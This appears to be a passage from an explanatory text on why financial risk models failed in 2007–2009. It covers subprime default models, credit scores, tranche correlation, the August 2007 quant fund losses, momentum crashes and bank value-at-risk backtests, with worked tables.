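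Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships estimated under one policy do not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Lucas was writing about models of the whole economy, but securitization changed lenders' incentives as a new policy would. On this view, adding data from before the change does not solve the problem and may make it worse by mixing data from two regimes. The critique also applies to bank capital rules that rely on default models, because the rules change what banks do.

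Some of the hard information also became less reliable. Gerardi and colleagues found that loans with a reported LTV of exactly 80% defaulted more often than loans slightly above or below that level, probably because many of these borrowers had taken out a second loan that was missing from the data. The borrowers at 80% did not pay higher interest rates for the extra risk.

### What an analyst could have predicted if house prices were known

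Gerardi and colleagues put most of the blame on house prices. They began with a test much like the one above, fitting a model to about two million subprime loans from 1999 to 2004. It predicted that 4.55% of the loans from 2005 and 2006 would default within a year, but 9.28% did. Since 4.60% of the earlier loans had defaulted, the prediction implied that the two groups were about equally risky, even though LTVs had risen and documentation had fallen.

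They read this as evidence that something other than looser lending standards caused most of the rise in defaults. But the test rules out only changes that appear in the data, and it would have given the same result if lenders had stopped collecting soft information.

Their next step was to separate two possible mistakes. If $f$ is foreclosures, $p$ is house prices and $t$ is time, then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}$$

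Analysts could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices ($df/dp$) or how those prices would move ($dp/dt$). To test the first possibility, Gerardi and colleagues fitted models using only data up to the end of 2004, then ran them with the house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates that actually followed.

With national data on individual loans, the model predicted that 7.9% of 2004 loans and 9.3% of 2005 loans would default within 36 months. This 18% increase would have been a useful warning, but the actual increase was much larger, because fewer 2004 loans defaulted than predicted and far more 2005 loans did.

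Loan data can make borrowers look safer than they are while house prices are rising. A borrower who can't keep up the payments may refinance twice during the boom and then default on the third loan. The data count this as two successes and one failure, although the household lost its home. Property records from Massachusetts avoid this problem because they follow each household from purchase to sale or foreclosure. They also cover the early 1990s, when house prices in the state had fallen by more than 20% from their peak.

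| Massachusetts data used to fit the model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 subprime buyers | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2005 subprime buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, no price fall | about 85% | 63% |
| 1990–2004, with a price fall | a little over half | about a third |

The model fitted to the longer history produced worse forecasts, although that history included a crash. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the 1990s, so the longer sample provided little evidence of how such buyers behave when prices fall. Their estimated risk of foreclosure was 3.4 times that of other buyers in the longer sample, against 5.5 times in the shorter one. In the results of Gerardi and colleagues, the benefit seems to have come from following households instead of loans, although they concluded that records from a region with a past crash would have improved forecasts. The shorter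 sample contained almost no owners who owed more than their homes were worth, but the model extrapolated to them quite well, partly because of the mathematical form the researchers had chosen.

### What analysts did predict

Gerardi and colleagues also read reports that analysts at JP Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers wrote during the boom, and quoted them without identifying which bank each quote came from. In August 2005, analysts at one bank set out five scenarios for house prices. They gave a 50% probability to growth slowing to 5%, 30% to faster growth, 15% to three years without growth, and 5% to a "meltdown" of −5% growth for three years. In the meltdown, they expected losses of 17.1% of the original value of the loans. House prices then did slightly worse than in that scenario, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22%.

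The analysts' estimate of $df/dp$ was therefore very good. It is harder to judge the 5% estimate, because events with a 5% probability do happen. But other reports gave weak reasons for similar confidence. One called the risk of a national fall in prices "remote" and noted that annual price growth had not been negative since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation.

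Comparing cities could partly make up for the lack of a national price fall in the data, because prices had grown at very different rates in different places. In April 2006 one bank compared Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the borrowers took out their loans, with Bakersfield, California, where they had risen 88%. The share of borrowers behind on their payments was 20% in Greeley and 2% in Bakersfield. Extending the bank's curve of delinquency against price growth to a 20% fall in prices would have given a delinquency rate of 35% in May 2008, when the actual rate was 39%.

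S&P was the exception. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half of a mortgage pool and by 10% for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade tranches. Analysts at one of the banks ran the same scenario and published a loss estimate more than twice as high. Both were still optimistic about subprime securities, S&P because it underestimated the effect of a fall in prices, and the analysts because they thought a large fall unlikely. In November 2007 S&P changed its model to predict about 60% more defaults on loans without documentation.

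### Separating the two accounts

The strongest evidence for a change in lending is that the models' errors began before house prices fell. National house prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so a national price fall cannot explain the 24-month outcomes of loans made in 2004 or earlier. Yet the model of Rajan and colleagues missed 56% of the defaults on loans made in 2004. Adding house prices to the refitted models made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

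The loss of soft information explains the earliest errors less well. It should have made the errors larger for low-documentation loans, but for the 2001 and 2002 vintages they were about the same at both documentation levels, and a gap appeared only with the 2003 loans. The model did not include unemployment, so the weak economy after the 2001 recession may explain some of the early errors.

House prices explain about half of the error for the worst vintages. When Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted models the actual growth in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, the average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. The remaining errors were still larger for low-documentation loans.

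The remaining defaults were not necessarily all the effect of worse lending, because a state average hides large differences between neighbourhoods, and the model had learned the effect of prices mostly from years in which they rose, when few owners had lost all their equity. On the other hand, easy lending may have helped to push prices up, in which case lenders were also partly responsible for the damage from falling prices. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledged that their models often predicted too few defaults. They gave two possible reasons, a hidden decline in lending standards and a poor model of the effect of prices, and wrote that no existing research had distinguished between them.

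Many subprime loans had a low "teaser" interest rate that rose after two or three years, and commentators offered the jump in payments as a third explanation for defaults. *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults*, by Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, found that most defaults on these loans came long before the rate changed. It also partly blamed falling house prices.

Later data suggest that securitization was not the only reason default models fail. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used mortgages of all kinds, including those that lenders had kept. They fitted models to each year's loans from 2004 to 2016 and tested each model on every year in that range. Both logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, could be very inaccurate for years other than the one they were fitted to. This was also true after 2008, when the private securitization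 market had almost disappeared.

Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that the link between what lenders know when they make a loan and what later happens to borrowers, such as a job loss or a fall in home value, changes over time. Fitting the models to loans from both good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little to stabilize random forests. This qualifies the warning about mixing regimes, at least for logistic regression.

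The evidence suggests that falling house prices made a growing error disastrous. The change in lending better explains the gap between documentation levels. Prices explain much of the jump in the last two vintages, but how much of the rest was due to lenders is uncertain.

### Did credit scores still rank borrowers correctly?

The failures described so far were mainly failures of calibration. Lower scores still indicated higher risk, and in the data of Rajan and colleagues, low-score borrowers defaulted even more often, relative to high-score borrowers, than the model had predicted. But the ranking of individual loans seems to have become less accurate. When the researchers used the model's predictions to explain actual defaults, the pseudo-R², a measure of fit, fell from about 3% for 2001 loans to 1% for 2006 loans. The original model's pseudo-R² had been 7% on the data used to fit it.

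*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) used credit reports for a random sample of one million US households from 2004 to 2015 to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default. It defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years, the outcome that credit scores are designed to predict. The paper measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The score's AUC averaged about 85%, equivalent to a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (twice the AUC minus one), but it dropped notably between 2007 and 2009.

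A likely reason is that many borrowers with good scores also fell behind on their payments. Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal (2022) found a marked rise in mortgage delinquencies among people with high scores during the housing crisis. Defaults among these borrowers can lower the Gini even if riskier groups still default more often. In the earlier example with three groups of 1,000 borrowers, default rates of 1%, 2% and 4% gave a Gini of 0.29. If the rates rose to 4%, 6% and 9% instead of tripling, the groups would stay in the right order, but the Gini would fall to 0.19.

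Albanesi and Vamossy avoided this drop with a machine-learning model that used only information from credit reports. Its AUC stayed at about 91% throughout. They fitted it to data from two years before each test, so predictions for the second quarter of 2008 came from a model fitted to the second quarter of 2006. The amounts borrowers owed accounted for 49% of the variation in the model's rankings, compared with a reported 30% for conventional scores, which gave more weight to the length of credit history and to new credit. This suggests that conventional scores did not fully use the evidence of risk in heavily indebted borrowers' credit reports.

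### How errors grew inside rated securities

A AAA tranche loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults, so its risk depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. The standard model of credit losses introduced earlier shows how much this matters. In a very large pool, the probability that the default rate exceeds a level $d$ is

$$P(\text{default rate} > d) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(d)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

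$PD$ is again the average probability of default, and $\rho$ is the borrowers' dependence on shared conditions.

If a tranche is safe until the pool loses 20% of its value, and lenders lose half of each loan that defaults, the tranche loses money only when more than 40% of borrowers default. The table shows the probability of that for two values of each input.

| | $\rho$ = 5% | $\rho$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
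| $PD$ = 10% | 0.0002% | 0.9% |
| $PD$ = 20% | 0.4% | 8.5% |

Either mistake alone leaves the probability of the loss below 1%. With both, a loss the analyst expected about once in 500,000 cases happens about once in 12.

The most important shared condition for mortgages was the level of house prices. One bank's analysts pointed out in 2005 that past price falls had been regional and had come with deep regional recessions. If that pattern had continued, a pool of loans from many states would have been well diversified, with a low $\rho$. But prices fell nationally, which affected borrowers everywhere at once. Treating such a fall as almost impossible led to errors in both the average default rate and the correlation.

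The ratings did not make up for the weaknesses of the default models. Rajan and colleagues compared pools of 2005 and 2006 loans and found at best a weak relationship between a pool's prediction error and the protection beneath its AAA tranches. If the rating agencies had recognized the change in lending, the pools with the largest errors should have had the most protection. Calomiris (2008) argued that the agencies' unrealistic assumptions about subprime risk were no secret, and blamed investors' losses on a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients.

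## Quantitative equity strategies in August 2007 and spring 2009

As losses on subprime mortgages mounted in the summer of 2007, several hedge funds that owned no mortgages also lost money. These funds chose shares with computer models and had been among the most consistently profitable in the industry. By mid-August, newspapers were reporting that they had lost 5% to 30% for the month, mostly from August 7 to 9.

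Quantitative equity funds keep their trades secret, so outsiders cannot test what they did. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, instead simulated a simple published strategy of the same general type.

### Buying losers and selling winners

Every day the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best. To sell short is to borrow a share and sell it, in the hope of buying it back later at a lower price. The amount invested in share $i$ on day $t$ is

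$$w_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of shares, $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return on the previous day, and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all $N$ shares on that day. A negative amount is a short sale. The amounts add up to zero, so purchases equal short sales.

Suppose there are three shares, with an average return of 1% yesterday. The table scales the positions to $100 on each side.

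| Share | Return yesterday | Difference from average | Position | Return today | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5% | +4 points | Short $100 | −1% | $1.00 |
| B | 0% | −1 point | Buy $25 | 0% | $0.00 |
| C | −2% | −3 points | Buy $75 | +2% | $1.50 |

The fund earns 2.5% on its capital of $100. If bad news had lowered all three returns by a further 10 percentage points, the fund would have lost $10 more on its purchases and gained $10 more on its short sale. Traders therefore call such a strategy market-neutral, although holding equal amounts on both sides protects the fund only if both sides react equally to the market.

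The strategy makes money when prices partly reverse from one day to the next. One reason for these reversals is that investors overreact to news. Another is that a share may have fallen only because somebody needed to sell it quickly, and a fund that buys it earns a return for holding it until other buyers arrive. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as when a large investor sells for several days in a row. Its losses were therefore useful for detecting large forced sales.

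### Twelve years of shrinking profits

Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on almost all US shares priced between $5 and $2,000, from January 1995 to August 2007. The Sharpe ratios below assume a risk-free rate of zero. The last column gives the leverage a fund would have needed to match the strategy's average return in 1998.

| Year | Average daily return | Daily standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Leverage to match 1998 |
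|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 0.40% | 53.9 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 0.84% | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 1.68% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 0.52% | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 0.72% | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The backtest leaves out trading costs, so no fund could have earned the returns it shows for the early years. In 1995 the strategy would have had to adjust positions in about 4,800 stocks every day, when most exchanges quoted prices in steps of 12.5 cents. The profits also came mainly from the smallest companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade. In 1995 the average daily return was 3.57% for the smallest tenth of companies and 0.04% for the largest tenth.

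Overfitting was not the problem. Economists had published the rule in 1990, so the backtest was in effect an out-of-time test lasting more than twelve years, and the rule's only adjustable setting is the one-day lag. The strategy made money on average in every year of the test.

Khandani and Lo attributed the decline in returns to more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. In one large database, the assets of hedge funds that bought some shares and shorted others had grown to more than $160 billion by the start of 2007. Investors still expected the returns they were used to, so many managers borrowed more.

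### Four days in August

Regulators measure leverage by adding a fund's purchases and short sales and dividing by its capital. Under the ordinary US rule, a fund needs at least $100 million to buy $100 million of shares and short another $100 million, a ratio of 2:1. The backtest assumes this ratio. Under looser arrangements, a fund could hold the same positions with $25 million, a ratio of 8:1, which makes every gain and loss four times as large relative to its capital.

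| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Three days added together | −6.85% | −27.40% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 2006 volatility, the standard deviation of a three-day return is $0.52\% \times \sqrt{3} = 0.90\%$, so the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations. Friday's gain was 11.4 daily standard deviations. Over the whole week, the strategy lost an unremarkable 0.43% without extra leverage.

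Few leveraged funds could simply hold their positions until Friday. A fund with $25 million of capital and $100 million each in long and short positions would have lost $6.85 million by Thursday evening. With $18.15 million left and about the same positions, its leverage would have risen to 11:1 without any new borrowing. Lenders might well have refused to accept that much leverage, and many managers had their own leverage limits. The table shows how the fund's choice on Thursday evening would have affected its result, ignoring trading costs.

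| Choice on Thursday evening | Positions on each side | Capital on Friday evening | Result since Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $100 million | $24.1 million | −4% |
| Return to 8:1 | $73 million | $22.4 million | −10% |
| Sell half | $50 million | $21.1 million | −16% |
| Sell everything | $0 | $18.2 million | −27% |

Reducing risk after a large loss, though normally prudent, made the loss permanent in this case, and the sales pushed prices further against every fund with similar positions.

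### How one forced sale could spread

Khandani and Lo proposed that the losses began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed a market-neutral portfolio. It may have needed cash after losing money on mortgages, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has shorted. This lowers the prices of the first group and raises the prices of the second, so any fund with the same positions loses money on both. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moves prices further.

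This process does not depend on how good the strategy is. Khandani and Lo imagined several large funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and short shares with even ones. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money, even though the rule is arbitrary.

Quantitative funds tended to hold the same shares because they tested their ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used the same commercial risk software. Backtesting therefore probably contributed to the crowding, which no individual fund's backtest could detect.

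Price movements fit this account. The S&P 500 rose on August 7 and 8, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the first losses. The simulated strategy did worst among mid-sized companies, losing 9.33% over three days in one group. These companies' shares were probably the most attractive to such funds, because shares in smaller companies were too hard to trade in bulk and shares in larger companies offered little profit. Friday's rebound also suggests temporary selling pressure, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect.

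Khandani and Lo stressed that all of this evidence is indirect and warned that they might be "far off the mark". They had no records of any fund's trades or borrowing, and had simulated only one simple strategy in one country. They could not tell whether a lender had forced the first sale or several managers had independently decided to reduce risk.

Records of individual trades later supported much of the account. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 US companies between July and September 2007. They ranked the companies by five measures that such funds commonly used, three of how cheap a share was and two of recent momentum in its price or earnings. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in shares near the top or bottom of the rankings. The rankings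 explained more than 10% of the daily differences in trading volume between companies in early August, after never explaining more than 5% in the first half of 2007.

This is better evidence than the price pattern because it shows heavy trading in the shares that the funds were likely to hold. It also puts the start of the selling earlier, in July. The researchers identified a short wave of selling on August 1, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market opening until about 1 p.m.

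Khandani and Lo also tried to explain why the worst losses came only on August 8 and 9. A version of the strategy that traded every five minutes had earned an average of 0.05% per trade on August 1, but lost 0.19% per trade on August 8. They inferred that traders who normally bought what others were selling had suffered losses and withdrawn. Unlike official market makers, hedge funds doing this had no duty to continue. This part of the account is less certain, because it rests on simulated profits and on how far prices moved for a given amount of trading. The journal version (2011) kept both explanations, but who sold first and why remained unknown.

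### No stress in August 1998

The backtest included the hedge-fund crisis of August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management and other funds that traded bonds with borrowed money had to sell as their losses grew, much as the share-trading funds did nine years later. But Khandani and Lo found that the crisis had little or no effect on their simulated strategy in August and September 1998. An analyst who checked the strategy against this crisis, the most relevant on record, would have been reassured.

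Khandani and Lo suggested three reasons for the difference. In 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, so losses in one were less likely to force sales of the other. Less money was invested in strategies of this kind, and the funds probably used less leverage. None of these conditions is visible in past share prices. Even if each fund's orders barely move prices, as is usually assumed, the combined orders of all the funds may move them substantially. Danielsson made a similar objection to VaR limits, which can make many banks sell at once.

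The strategy's earlier returns showed that losses this large were possible, though not what would cause them. In 2000 its daily standard deviation was 1.68%, more than three times that of 2006. Measured against the volatility of 2000, the three-day loss of August 2007 was only 2.4 standard deviations. A fund at 8:1 leverage would have expected a daily standard deviation of about 2% if it looked only at 2006, but almost 7% if it used the volatility of 2000. High leverage had come to seem necessary as returns fell, and calm markets made it look safe.

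### "25-standard deviation moves"

David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said in August 2007 that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The bank's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculated how often a 25-standard deviation loss should happen if daily results follow a normal distribution.

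| Size of loss in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

A loss of about 5.4 standard deviations would be expected once in 100,000 years, the frequency press commentators gave for the moves. A single 25-standard-deviation loss is far rarer, about as likely as winning the UK lottery's top prize 21 or 22 times in a row. Dowd and colleagues asked whether investors would rather trust their money to people who were that unlucky or people who were incompetent.

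The assumptions behind the calculation must be wrong, because bad luck is not a believable explanation. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point about two Long-Term Capital Management partners who called their fund's losses a "10 sigma" event. Taleb compares the claim to measuring a table with a ruler, when the result may reveal more about the ruler than about the table.

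A single daily loss of ten standard deviations is very strong evidence against a normal distribution of returns. Suppose the alternative is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of returns with more extreme values. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it produces a loss at least that large about once in 19 years. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially favored the normal distribution at odds of a million to one should, after one such day, put the odds against it at about 28 trillion to one.

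Dowd and colleagues mentioned the possibility of more extreme values in a footnote, but dismissed it as irrelevant because the probability would still be tiny. How tiny depends on the distribution. Under the t distribution above, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. However, two on successive days would still happen only about once in 22 million years if the days were independent. Viniar's "several days in a row" therefore suggests that the standard deviation had changed, and that Goldman was dividing August's losses by the volatility of a calmer period. Khandani and Lo similarly concluded that either extreme returns are far more common than the normal distribution implies, or volatility sometimes jumps.

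### The momentum crash of 2009

Momentum strategies make almost the opposite bet, over a longer period. They buy shares that have risen over the past year and short those that have fallen. In *Momentum Crashes* (2015, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2016), Daniel and Moskowitz followed one version from 1927 to March 2013. Each month it ranked US shares by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, then bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. It earned an average of 17.9% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the whole share market.

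The strategy lost 42% in March 2009 and 46% in April. An investor who resized the positions each month to match the remaining capital would have lost about 69% in two months. The damage came from the short sales. Between March and May, the shares the strategy would have bought rose by 8%, while those it would have shorted rose by 163%.

A worse crash occurred in 1932, after share prices had fallen about 90% from their 1929 peak. The strategy lost 61% in July and 74% in August, or about 90% in total. Past losers again rebounded, gaining 232% in two months, while past winners rose 32%.

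The cause is a change in the strategy's exposure to the market. A share's beta is the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. After a large fall in the market, the worst performers are mostly companies with high betas, and the best performers are mostly companies with low ones. In March 2009 the past losers included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors, and the average company in the group had fallen 84% from its peak. Betas can rise above 3 for the losers and fall below 0.5 for the winners, so buying winners and shorting an equal amount of losers is no longer market-neutral. If the market then rises by 10%, the losers rise by about 30% and the winners by about 5%, and the strategy loses about 25%.

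The exposure is also lopsided. When the market had fallen over the previous two years, the strategy lost about 1.5% for each 1% that the market rose, but gained only 0.7% for each 1% that it fell. One explanation is that the shares of a company close to bankruptcy cannot fall much further in value but can rise a lot. But Daniel and Moskowitz found the same pattern in currencies and commodities, where this explanation does not work, and left the question open.

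These conditions made the crashes partly predictable. Fourteen of momentum's 15 worst months followed a two-year fall in the market, and the market rose in all 15. The strategy earned an average of about 2.0% a month in ordinary times but lost 0.7% a month after a two-year fall. Returns were particularly poor if the market had also been volatile. However, the timing of a crash was hard to predict, since 183 of the 1,035 months in the data followed a two-year fall and most of those brought no crash. Momentum did well while the market was still falling before March 2009, so an investor who re-estimated the relationship between market falls and poor momentum returns every month would have seen it weaken just before the crash.

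Daniel and Moskowitz tested a version of the momentum strategy that took smaller positions when the forecast return was low or the forecast risk was high. It based each month's forecast only on earlier data, and from 1934 to 2013 it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.19, against 0.68 for the fixed version. This probably overstates what an investor could have achieved, because they chose the form of the forecast after seeing the crashes, and the version sometimes took positions more than five times the normal size and had higher trading costs.

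A backtest that used future data made hedging look like a remedy for momentum's losses in the 1930s. Grundy and Martin argued in 2001 that investors could have avoided those losses by hedging the strategy's market exposure, but their backtest estimated each month's exposure partly from data for the following five months. When Daniel and Moskowitz used only past data, the hedged strategy did worse than the unhedged one between 1927 and 1939.

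A longer history would have revealed the danger of a momentum crash, but older share prices could not have shown what happens when many leveraged funds close the same positions. The momentum strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.13 from 1950 to 1974 and 1.18 from 1975 to 1999, so a backtest over those fifty years would have looked excellent. From 1927 to 1949 the ratio was only 0.25. Jegadeesh and Titman's 1993 study, which made the strategy famous, used data from 1965 to 1989. The worst month of that period in Daniel and Moskowitz's series was a loss of 24%, about half the loss of April 2009. But Jegadeesh and Titman had also reported that momentum performed poorly before the Second World War.

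## Bank value-at-risk models in the crisis, 2007 to 2009

Banks' VaR models began to fail in the same summer as the quantitative funds. The Swiss bank UBS had reported no exceptions since 1998, although a correct 99% model would have produced about 20 between 1999 and 2006. It then reported 16 in the third quarter of 2007, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. It had 29 in all of 2007 and 50 in 2008, while a correct model would have produced about five over the two years.

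### Five US banks before and after June 2007

Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen studied the daily VaRs and trading results that five large US banks had reported to the Fed. Each bank's data start between 1999 and 2005 and continue through the main events of the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen split the data at June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation. A fourth adjusted the method to give recent volatility more influence, and the fifth simulated market movements from a fitted distribution.

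In the table, the "actual 1% loss" is the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days in that period.

| Bank | Exception rate before | Exception rate in the crisis | Average VaR ÷ actual 1% loss, before | Average VaR ÷ actual 1% loss, in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 3.5 | 0.30 |
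| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | – | 0.53 |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaRs were about twice as high as necessary, or higher. During the crisis they were too low at every bank, and Bank 2's average VaR was less than a tenth of what it should have been. Banks 2 and 4 each had a day when the loss exceeded the VaR by more than 25 standard deviations of the bank's daily results, even though the data used to calculate that standard deviation include the crisis.

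### How a full-sample pass hides a crisis

When O'Brien and Szerszen tested each bank's whole record, the exception rate did not differ significantly from 1% at four of the five banks, because years with almost no exceptions offset the many exceptions during the crisis. Only the test for clustering of exceptions rejected the models at all five banks.

Data from named banks show how this happens. Tran's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Value-at-Risk estimates*, reconstructs daily VaRs and trading results for seven banks in six countries by reading them point by point from graphs in annual reports. Tran Manh and Tran (2023), *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, is a later journal article on the subject. The thesis covers 2001 to 2012, with shorter records for some banks, and dates the crisis from June 2007 to June 2009. A correct model would have produced about five exceptions in those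 525 trading days. The last column gives the results of Kupiec's coverage test on each bank's total exceptions.

| Bank | Before | Crisis | After | Total | Expected total | Test on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intesa Sanpaolo | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | Fails, too few |
| Scotiabank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 28 | Fails, too few |
| Banco Santander | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | Fails, too few |
| Bank of America | 4 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 30 | Fails, too few |
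| Royal Bank of Canada | 0 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 30 | Fails, too few |
| Deutsche Bank | 0 | 31 | 7 | 38 | 30 | Passes |
| Société Générale | 3 | 35 | 4 | 42 | 20 | Fails, too many |

Deutsche Bank is the only bank that passes, even though it had exceptions at about six times the expected rate during the crisis. It would have failed Kupiec's test at the end of June 2009, with a statistic of 4.0, just above the threshold of 3.84. Three and a half calmer years lowered the statistic to 1.9 by the end of 2012.

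The results for Bank of America and Royal Bank of Canada are even more misleading. During the crisis, both banks' losses exceeded VaR about three times as often as they should have, yet the test on the whole period rejects their models for being too cautious. Royal Bank of Canada lost C$730 million on its worst day, while its VaR averaged C$51 million and never rose above C$97 million during the crisis. Tran calculated that its VaR would have needed to be 2.26 times as high to pass the coverage test for those two years. Before the crisis, the bank could have cut its VaR by 79% and still passed.

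The clustering test can mislead in the opposite way. Bank 2 in the US data had exceptions on one crisis day in ten, but O'Brien and Szerszen found no significant clustering within the crisis because the rate of exceptions was steadily high. The clustering shows up only when the sample also includes the quiet years, which hide the problem in the coverage test.

Basel's official count has an advantage here because it covers only the latest twelve months, and a longer record would have diluted the crisis exceptions. A bank with exceptions on 4% of days should expect ten in 250 days, enough for the red zone. Even Bank 5, with the lowest crisis rate, should have expected about seven, enough for the yellow zone. Although a year of data is too little to detect a small error in a VaR model, the errors in the crisis were large.

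Tran also found that three of the seven banks had fewer exceptions than expected even during the crisis, so not every bank's VaR was too low.

### Why VaR rose so slowly

The US banks calculated VaR from one to five years of market history, about three on average. Some updated that history daily and others only once a quarter, so on average it was about a month out of date.

Suppose volatility doubles overnight and VaR stays where it was. If results follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR equals 2.33 of the old standard deviations, which is only 1.16 of the new ones. The probability of a larger loss is

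$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2.33}{2}\right) \approx 12\%$$

The bank should now expect an exception about every eight trading days instead of every hundred.

Under historical simulation, the VaR rises only as days from the new regime replace old ones. If a share $w$ of the window comes from the new regime, and $v$ is the VaR in old standard deviations, then in a large sample $v$ solves

$$w\,\Phi(-v/2) + (1-w)\,\Phi(-v) = 0.01$$

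and the bank has exceptions on a share $\Phi(-v/2)$ of days.

| Amount of new data in the window | Exception rate, one-year window | Exception rate, three-year window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| One month | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Three months | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Six months | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| One year | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If the market data are a month old, the bank reaches each row of the table a month later. With that delay and a three-year window, exceptions would occur on an average of about 5.6% of days over the first year and a half.

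The real banks' VaRs started out about twice as high as necessary, so they would have been roughly correct if volatility had doubled. But the standard deviation of daily results rose about threefold at Banks 1, 3 and 5, which would have raised the exception rate to about 6% at first. It rose sevenfold at Bank 4 and sixteenfold at Bank 2, largely because of a few very large losses.

O'Brien and Szerszen measured how slowly the banks' VaRs adjusted by separating fast swings from slow ones. In the crisis, swings lasting less than a quarter accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the banks' VaRs. The average VaR of the five banks rose slowly until late 2008. Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* describes a survey of major banks worldwide by the trade magazine *Risk*, which similarly found the sharpest increases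 in the last quarter of that year.

Danielsson had warned that VaR limits could make banks sell at the same time. The five banks' VaRs rose together, with pairwise correlations of 0.58 to 0.82, mostly far higher than before. However, the rise took months, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that this was fast enough to cause the rapid selling that the theory predicts. Their data also leave out hedge funds and foreign banks.

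Fees, by contrast, reduced the number of exceptions. As in the 1998 data, the US banks included fees in their trading results but not in VaR, which made the models look more cautious before the crisis and less inadequate during it. Fees cannot explain all of the earlier caution, because Intesa Sanpaolo and Banco Santander left them out of their backtests and still had only three exceptions before the crisis, when they should have had about twelve.

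The length of the data window does not explain why some banks had so many more exceptions than others. Société Générale had 35 exceptions in the crisis and Scotiabank had 2, although both used historical simulation with little more than a year of data (260 and 300 days). What the banks held, and whether their models included the risks of those holdings, probably mattered more. UBS had 25 exceptions in the last quarter of 2008 and two in the first quarter of 2009. In its first-quarter report, UBS (2009) attributed the improvement to newer market data and a better representation of risks in the model. Its average one-day VaR was slightly lower than in the previous quarter, so smaller positions or calmer markets may also have helped.

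VaR calculated from a long window of past data is slow to rise when volatility increases and slow to fall when it decreases. Bank of America used three years of data, and its average VaR was higher after the crisis than during it.

| Bank of America | Average VaR | Actual 1% loss |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 to May 2007 | $46 million | $21 million |
| June 2007 to June 2009 | $120 million | $142 million |
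| July 2009 to December 2012 | $169 million | $63 million |

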